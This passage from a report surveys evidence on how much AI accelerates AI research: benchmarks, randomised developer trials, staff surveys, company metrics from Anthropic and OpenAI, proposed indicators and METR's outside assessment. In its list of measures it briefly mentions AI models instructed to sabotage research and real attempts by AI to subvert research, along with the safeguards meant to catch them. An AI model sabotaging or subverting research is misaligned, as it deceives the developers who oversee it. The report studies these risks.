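| Epoch AI's work tasks | How to produce work that meets an employee's standard | No | Epoch AI's staff, with a rubric |

Task length doesn't explain the results well. The average expert run in TasteVal cost $9,123. Experts were paid $119 an hour, so a run could have included up to about 77 hours of their work. Comparing two proposals takes far less time, yet models did worse at it. Longer tasks may still be harder, other things being equal, but TasteVal breaks its long task into many short decisions and returns a result after each one.

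There is better evidence for feedback, because Jaffe and Sherburn tested it directly. They made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model received no practice data, no scores and no exact description of how the final score would be calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their own scores.

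If Opus 5.5 lost the same share as Opus 5.0, its multiplier would drop from 2.3 to about 1.1. So lack of feedback could remove most of its lead over the experts, but wouldn't by itself make it much worse than they were. In almost every run, the models also partly made up for the missing feedback by building their own test data. That works when the goal is a better language model, but it's much harder when the goal is a useful evaluation or an interesting research article.

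The lack of feedback also helps explain the mistake in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment. In TasteVal, a setting that ruined a fifth of the results would probably lower the practice score, and the model could then look for the cause. Epoch AI's task had no practice score, so GPT-6 Astra had to notice by itself that the result looked wrong.

Differences in scoring probably explain another part of the gap. TasteVal's program gives credit for a good final score regardless of how the model achieved it, and a strong result on one task can make up for a weak one on another. On Epoch AI's tasks, a single serious mistake can make otherwise good work unusable. TasteVal also compares models with experts who knew the field but were new to the particular problem, while Epoch AI expects what an employee familiar with its methods and style would produce. The same model could therefore beat TasteVal's experts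 and still fall short of Epoch AI's standard.

Nobody has yet varied the marking while keeping the tasks the same, so the share of the gap due to marking is unknown. A useful experiment would have experts mark TasteVal runs as research reports, with points for checking surprising results and explaining what they mean. Fable 5.1 tends not to repeat experiments, which would probably lower its score more under expert marking than it does under automatic scoring.

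Even if feedback and marking explained the whole gap, the tests would still measure different parts of research. TasteVal gives every model a problem that somebody has already judged worth solving, while METR's design task leaves much of that judgement to the model.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a model from the AI Futures Project that simulates how AI might speed up its own development. This moved the model's median forecast for AI far beyond human ability from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that AI models improve as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

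## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

In nearly all of these tests, a model works alone, whereas researchers at an AI company decide when to use a model, check its output and fix its mistakes. How much AI speeds them up depends on all of this, so measuring the speed-up requires comparing how long people take with and without AI.

People tend to use AI on tasks where they expect it to help, so comparing the tasks they did with AI to those they did without it would be misleading. A randomised trial avoids this problem by having participants list their tasks in advance, then randomly choosing which ones they may use AI for. With enough tasks, the two groups are about equally hard, so a large difference in average completion time probably comes from AI.

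Some early trials instead gave everyone the same task and chose at random who could use AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with 95 freelance programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, give the result as a 56% speed-up. But they object that the task, a very basic web server, was unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the AI's training data. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and found that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

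### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Becker and colleagues ran a trial for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average. A coin flip decided whether developers could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

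Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a cut, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning experts.

The slowdown estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Average times in the two groups differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the AI group had received slightly harder tasks. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 19%.

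Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. AI might have helped much more in a small new project or one the developers didn't know. The models used are also now long out of date.

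### Why a good score may not save time

The models in the trial already did well on coding benchmarks, but a model with a strong score can still slow developers down. Suppose a task takes a developer 120 minutes by hand. The developer first lets AI try, which takes time for writing the request, waiting and checking the result. If the AI fails, the developer still has to do the whole task by hand and spends more than 120 minutes in total.

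| Time spent on the AI attempt | Average total if AI succeeds 50% of the time | Average total if AI succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 70 minutes | 130 minutes | 94 minutes |

With a 50% success rate, AI saves half an hour in the first row and wastes ten minutes in the second. A benchmark measures only the success rate, while a trial also includes the time people spend making requests and checking the results.

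The success rate may also be too high. METR asked maintainers of several software projects to review AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A model that passes the tests on 80% of the problems might therefore produce an acceptable fix for only about 40%. In early results from their own projects, Becker and colleagues similarly found that AI agents often got the main function right but left out documentation or important tests.

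Trials can also show that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which tests of a model alone cannot. Speed-up also has no upper limit, and Becker pointed out in a talk at the AI Engineer conference that a measured speed-up could keep rising from 2× to 3× or 5× after a benchmark has reached its maximum.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February. The table converts the changes in time to speed-ups, where 1× means no effect:

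| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84× |
| 10 of the same people, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22× |
| 47 new people, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04× |

Both later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't prove that AI saved any time. But METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals.

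Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. A trial with all ten tasks would show a 20% saving. If the developer held back three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial would show only a 7% saving.

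*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, tries to estimate how much the tasks and developers missing from METR's data affect the measured speed-up. It puts the overall speed-up at 6%, or 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers with assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. Missing data of this kind could therefore hide a moderate speed-up, but getting from 6% to a doubling of speed would take much more extreme assumptions.

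The trial had other problems too. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR now calls this trial method "unreliable" and is looking for alternatives, such as having each person use AI on all of their tasks or none. People would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users would be even less willing to join.

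Both trials recruited open-source developers. AI researchers also choose experiments and interpret results, and much of their work depends on the speed of their company's computers, so AI's effect on their speed could be quite different. METR (2026) noted in May that most of the relevant experiments besides its own dated from 2024 or earlier, before AI could do much work independently.

### Time saved according to transcripts

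Records of people's conversations with coding agents are much cheaper to collect, and nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of METR's technical staff with the coding agent Claude Code. The method calculates

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

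The time spent with AI is counted in ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. To estimate the time without AI, a language model reads a summary of each transcript and judges how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same successful results. The estimate excludes failed work and the effort of setting up the agents. If a person sent messages in 12 different ten-minute periods, or two hours, and the model estimated ten hours for the same results, the speedup factor would be 10 ÷ 2, or 5.

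The time-savings factors calculated from the seven people's transcripts ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR treats these as rough upper limits on how much AI raised their productivity, because the estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI are usually too high. METR compared 34 of these estimates with estimates by people, and most were higher, although on average they were within a factor of two to three of the person's estimate. Several of the staff also estimated their own time savings, and every answer was lower than the factor calculated from that person's transcripts.

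The method also treats every hour of finished work as equally valuable. In a check of eight code changes by one person, work that wouldn't have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate for OpenAI's Codex software has the same problem, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. If people can supervise several agents at once, trials that time one task after another may miss part of the gain. However, the extra agents may be doing less important work.

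### What Anthropic's staff report

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. According to a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, they estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times the output without AI. The survey was small enough for one answer to change the mean considerably. If all 16 gave a figure, leaving out the 700% estimate would lower the mean to about 115%.

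Anthropic also asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company's February risk report relied heavily on the answers. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this use of the survey. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as one who put it close to zero.

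METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people still chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

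METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on these employees. But contacting only people with worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and the option to give any percentage. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because of its own tests and the model's months of public use.

In April, Anthropic reported two surveys about Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its tools. In the second, technical staff estimated how much more productive the model made them compared with using no AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about 4×. METR describes this second survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

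Anthropic didn't publish the exact question, and Redwood Research points out that "4×" could mean very different things:

- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees without AI.
- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.

The last of these would be by far the most impressive, because four people rarely achieve as much as one person with four times as many hours. Redwood Research thought a 4× speed-up in this sense was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55×, with low confidence. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than 2×, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power.

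### Speed, value and the 12× figure

The answers to METR's own survey depended heavily on the question. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3× for speed but 1.4× to 2× for value, depending on how the value question was worded. In one version, respondents estimated how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

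Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, probably in part because they knew about the developers who had felt faster while working more slowly. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains in value of at least 10× on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

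By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12× from the company's internal models, according to Cotra, who doesn't say how many people were asked or what they were asked. Cotra thinks 12× is plausible because it is close to a rough estimate of 10×, worked backwards from the acceleration that METR had found at Anthropic. The rise from 4× in the spring could be due to better models, different respondents or a different question.

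The early-2025 trial gives a rough idea of how wrong self-reports can be. Developers thought AI had sped them up by 1.25×, but the true figure was 0.84×, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce 12× to about 8× and 4× to about 2.7×, which would still be large speed-ups. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for people with newer tools and more practice. But misjudged time alone probably can't explain the high figures, and the difference between time and value may matter more.

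### From a faster task to a faster project

Because of Amdahl's law, a project usually speeds up much less than the tasks AI helps with. If AI makes 60% of the work five times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes about 1.9 times faster, or 1 / (0.4 + 0.12).

A true 12× speed-up would require AI to speed up nearly all of a researcher's work. If the tasks AI doesn't speed up used to take more than a twelfth of the time (about 8%), a 12× speed-up would be impossible however fast the rest became. Meetings and reading alone could easily take that much.

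It also matters whether the 60% was measured before or after people started using AI. Cunningham (2026) examines this in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*. Suppose AI makes coding four times faster. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that mix of work now goes 1.6 times faster overall. If coding instead takes half of an eight-hour day with AI, those four hours produce what used to take 16, so the whole day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, which is a speed-up of 2.5 times.

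The second figure is higher because people do more of whatever AI has made cheap. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Writing a document takes an hour, and changing some code takes five hours without AI but only one hour with it. The engineer spends half the day on each kind of work, so the output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. There are three ways to calculate the gain:

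| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7× |
| Increase in value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2× |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3× |

The middle row assumes that the value of the work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two measures as long as people divide their time sensibly. Transcripts and questions about speed mostly measure the new tasks, so they tend to overstate the gain in value.

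A speedup measured by time can far exceed the gain in the value of the work. METR's survey report describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a small website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Measured by time, the whole week is 3.9 times as productive, although the website may hardly matter. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

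Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, tries to estimate the gain in value at Anthropic from the increase in code. Anthropic had reported that its staff added eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that AI helps only with coding. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers have changed what they do.

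Kwa's main formula allows for this by letting extra code partly replace other kinds of work. The speed-up is the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time that coding used to take, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8×. The result stays between about 2.75× and 2.9× across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. But if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the useful increase is only fourfold and the speed-up falls to 2×. It would fall further if much of the code were barely useful, or if researchers wrote more of it because coding with AI is fun.

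Kwa's best guess is a speedup of about 2.5×, though others at METR disagree. The estimate covers only coding agents, so AI help with other work could make the total speedup higher. It also describes the spring of 2026, so it doesn't contradict the 12× that staff reported in November. Anthropic could make such estimates more reliable by measuring how its researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now.

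## Company figures and other indicators of automation in practice

Kwa's estimate starts from a number Anthropic published about its own code. AI companies can collect many such numbers, including how much of their code AI writes, how long their AI agents run and what they spend on computers. Unlike benchmark scores, these numbers describe real research work. But the companies decide what to count and publish, and more activity doesn't always mean more research.

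### Code at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low even for merged code, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and ordinary programs generate some of the lines not credited to Claude.

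With the eightfold increase in code that Kwa used, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would have merged 800 in the second quarter of 2026, and Claude would have written at least 640 of them, or 80%. That leaves up to 160 lines from other sources, more than the engineer's total in 2024. Untracked Claude code and automatically generated lines probably account for many of the 160. Still, an 80% share doesn't mean people write 80% less code than before.

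Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to pad their code. But some of the code is for work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they probably did little to improve the next model.

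Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes a task without corrections from the user. For the most open-ended problems, this rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. The rate is more informative about research than a count of lines of code, but another Claude model judges the sessions, and staff may give the agent different tasks as they learn what it can do.

Another study compared the judgement of models and researchers. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

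The researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' ideas were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly in one decision out of ten and made strong choices in the other nine, a model with these results would have the better idea about 24% of the time. So the study shows that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

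### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers more of the research process. Fortune (2026) called it "an unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading AI company. The main figures on activity are from August 2026:

| Measure | OpenAI's figure | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Agents that run for hours but achieve little |
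| Agent use by the median researcher | More than $600 a day | A switch to more expensive models |
| Agent use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 a day | Running many agents on low-value work |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | More computing power |

The dollar figures use the prices that outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. At those prices, $600 a day comes to $150,000 over 250 working days, and a company would be unlikely to spend that much on a tool that doesn't help.

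An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the human staff's. The ratio of 3.1 doesn't measure how much work the agents get done. 3.1 agent-workdays add about 0.8 of a researcher's day if an agent achieves as much in an hour as a researcher does in 15 minutes, and more than six days if it achieves as much as a researcher does in two hours.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the user made no corrections, so many of OpenAI's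 successes would probably count as failures under Anthropic's definition.

OpenAI also leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose 60 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear. The success rate without the unclear sessions is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

Some of the best evidence is less direct. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because attendance fell. Longer running times alone wouldn't explain this, so agents are probably solving problems that used to take up colleagues' time. OpenAI still expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate and the supply of computing power will increasingly limit it.

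### A list of research tasks

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a task list that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The list has six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments and models, analysing results, and communicating. In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a tiny share of the total.

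OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A plan for a month of research might fit on one page, while the code to carry it out might fill hundreds. A low share of tokens therefore doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is better evidence that agents' influence is limited.

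Epoch AI rates each task on this scale:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
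| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The fourth category, "Run", shows how much a benchmark can leave out. It has three parts, which can be compared with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems:

| Part of "Run" | The work | What RE-Bench covers |
|---|---|---|
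| Monitoring runs | Watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting the run back on course | Only small runs within a short project |
| Operating hardware | Keeping large groups of machines healthy, busy and quick to recover | Nothing |
| Keeping models available | Making sure that models in public use stay fast and reliable | Nothing |

A model could get a top score on RE-Bench without being able to keep thousands of machines working. Company data can cover some of what the benchmark misses. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little other information. In about two hours, Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. This incident looks like a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, but one success that a company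 chose to publish doesn't show how often Claude can do this.

Counting automated tasks can mislead too, because tasks take different amounts of time. If AI fully automated 30 of 60 tasks but those 30 took up only a tenth of researchers' hours, 90% of the work would remain. Epoch AI also notes that AI systems may not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos to share results with colleagues. They could even make progress by methods that look nothing like today's research, which a list based on human work would miss.

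### Fourteen measures

A task list describes the work, but somebody still has to measure who does it and with what result. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, which fall into four groups by subject:

| Subject | Measures |
|---|---|
| Capability tests | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; the yearly fall in computing power needed to reach a given score |
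| Use in practice | Staff's views on AI's usefulness; AI's role in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; which actions AI may take without approval |
| Staffing and spending | The number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how a company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending |
| Oversight | How often safeguards catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research; tests for harmful behaviour; defects in AI's work; AI's real attempts to subvert research |

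Capability tests can give early warning, because a model can often do a task in a test before a company relies on it for real work. Most other measures show automation that has already happened, and they are more useful in combination. For example, if AI writes more of a company's code and the rate of serious defects rises, repairs may cancel some of the apparent gain.

**Researcher time.** A company could install software that uses AI to recognise what is on researchers' screens and calculates the share of time they spend on each activity. Outsiders could write the software, but only the company could collect the data, and it would have to protect its employees' privacy. A shift from writing code to directing agents and checking their work would be strong evidence of automation.

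The software wouldn't record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and it would count an hour of easy work the same as an hour of hard work. More time spent on checking could mean that AI does more of the work or that it makes more mistakes. A change in the company's priorities could also shift how people spend their time.

Companies can count their researchers from existing staff records, and outsiders can roughly estimate the number from sites such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues propose counting researchers by team and seniority, leaving out product, sales and legal staff. They would also track how widely researchers' performance varies, because AI may help some people much more than others.

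A fall in a company's number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced some of them, but a company may also cut jobs because it is short of money. The number could even rise as automation spreads, because hiring researchers becomes more worthwhile if AI makes each one more productive and the company still needs people for the remaining tasks. Toner and colleagues add that if automation happened quickly, people could lose their role in research well before they lost their jobs.

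**Distribution of computing power.** Companies track their computer use closely, so they could report how much goes to training, experiments, their own agents and outside customers. Growth in the computing power used by internal agents would suggest more automation, especially if it outpaced growth in customers' use. If both doubled, the company might just be getting bigger. The measure can also miss growth in automation, because if a new model needs half as much computing power for each task, agents can do twice as much work without any change in their share.

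A company may shift a lot of computing power for reasons unrelated to automation. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In one week, the number of chips it assigned to a type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed. The Astra figures alone would have wrongly suggested a large fall in training overall.

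**Capital share.** This is the share of research spending that goes to computing power:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ all research costs

It should rise as AI takes over work that companies used to pay people to do. Companies can calculate it from their accounts, and outsiders can sometimes set a lower limit. Epoch AI has estimated the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column below treats every cost except running models for customers as a research cost, which gives the lowest possible capital share:

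| Company and period | Total costs | Computing for research | Running models for customers | Lowest capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | $38 million | 51% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | $9 million | 60% |

If only half of Anthropic's remaining $2.9 billion went to research, its capital share would be 74%. The Chinese figures come from documents the companies had to publish when they went public. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, so they are less certain.

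The capital share can also rise just because a company buys more computers. Suppose it spends $60 million on computing power and $40 million on everything else in its research budget. If computing costs quadruple and the other costs double, the capital share rises from 60% to 75%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. This concern is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold each year.

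### Why the same data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues made a similar list of indicators after their 2025 workshop. They marked six as especially valuable, but only three of those as easy to collect: how long a task AI can complete, how fast AI research is progressing, and researchers' own impressions. The other three were how well AI handles messy tasks, how well it learns new things as it works, and the size and complexity of the tasks companies give it. The success rates from Anthropic and OpenAI now provide some information on the last.

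In their January 2026 report, they also said they knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or leading a research programme. TasteVal and *TASTE* have since covered parts of idea generation, but neither requires a model to direct a whole programme.

People may still disagree about AI progress even with better data. Some workshop participants expected automation to lead to very fast progress, while others expected progress to level off before AI matched people at everything. Each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. For instance, AI systems struggled at the time to use a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected progress to level off could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could see it as a software problem that companies would soon fix.

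Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. But it also found that an automatic Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Sceptics of fast progress can point to the bottleneck, but others can reply that AI is already removing it.

New data should change people's minds only if the two sides predicted different results. If both expected AI to write 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, learning that it does gives neither side a reason to change its mind. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, which would be a more useful sign that they will stay central to research.

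The share of work that AI does could also hide the most important change, a problem Chan and colleagues warn of. By Amdahl's law, research could go at most 20 times faster if AI did 95% of the work instantly. Automating the last 5% would remove that limit, but the share would rise by only five points. Toner and colleagues describe the reverse possibility, a "fizzle" in which AI does more and more of the research but its discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating.

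### What outsiders can find out

Only a few of these indicators can be estimated from public sources:

| Indicator | What outsiders can estimate | What the company would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Rough numbers and hiring trends | Researchers by team and seniority |
| Computing power | Rough totals and a broad split by spending | The share that internal agents use |
| Capital share | A lower limit for some companies | Research costs for staff and computing |
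| Researcher time | Almost nothing | All of it |
| AI's share of code and success on real tasks | Only what companies publish | Full data and definitions |
| Permissions, defects and attempts at subversion | Only what companies publish | Rules, records and incident reports |

Even companies' total computing resources are known only roughly. OpenAI has disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates about 1 million to 2.5 million at the end of 2025, a range it gives because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Anthropic's share-sale filing gives a more exact figure for spending, with $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows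 $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). But that total doesn't measure how much of the work Anthropic's agents do.

Existing laws require companies to disclose little of the missing information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a company can do that without publishing any figures on automation. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, but Toner and colleagues point out that it may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. A proposed US transparency law would make developers disclose the computing power they use to train and run a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Those figures wouldn't necessarily show how much of the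 computing power went to agents doing research.

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set requirements for agreements under which the government tests a leading developer's model before release. Each agreement would have to let the government ask how much the developer used AI to build the model. The developer might have to provide figures it already keeps, an estimate of how much of this work AI did without human review, and an explanation of the estimate. The government would also have to test whether the model can do AI research on its own.

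George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office says that the government has no reliable way to track how fast companies' internal AI capabilities are growing. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* page lists the bill as introduced, so it is not yet law.

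The bill would cover only developers that sign a testing agreement, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the answers. It also doesn't define "human review". One company might count a quick look at an agent's code as review, while another counts only a line-by-line check. Their estimates could then differ widely even if AI did the same share of the work at both. OpenAI wants a broader rule that would require it and other companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself.

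## Assessments by outsiders with access to internal data

No law requires AI companies to publish most of these figures, but a company can choose to show them to an outside evaluator. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how fast its models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI's help with the research. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

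Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which describes the access as "unprecedented". (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving itself.) The data included measures from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and from reinforcement learning. METR also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. An evaluator with such data can test explanations that other outsiders can only guess at. For example, Anthropic's training records would show whether it had begun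 to increase its computing power faster.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic could still decline requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company that moves computing power from safety to capabilities might improve its models faster without any extra help from AI, so the check could have helped rule out one possible cause of faster progress.

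METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. That problem is harder to fix than payment, because an evaluator that depends on voluntary access always has some reason to be gentle. But Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the result probably doesn't just reflect their prior beliefs.

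### Measuring a change of pace

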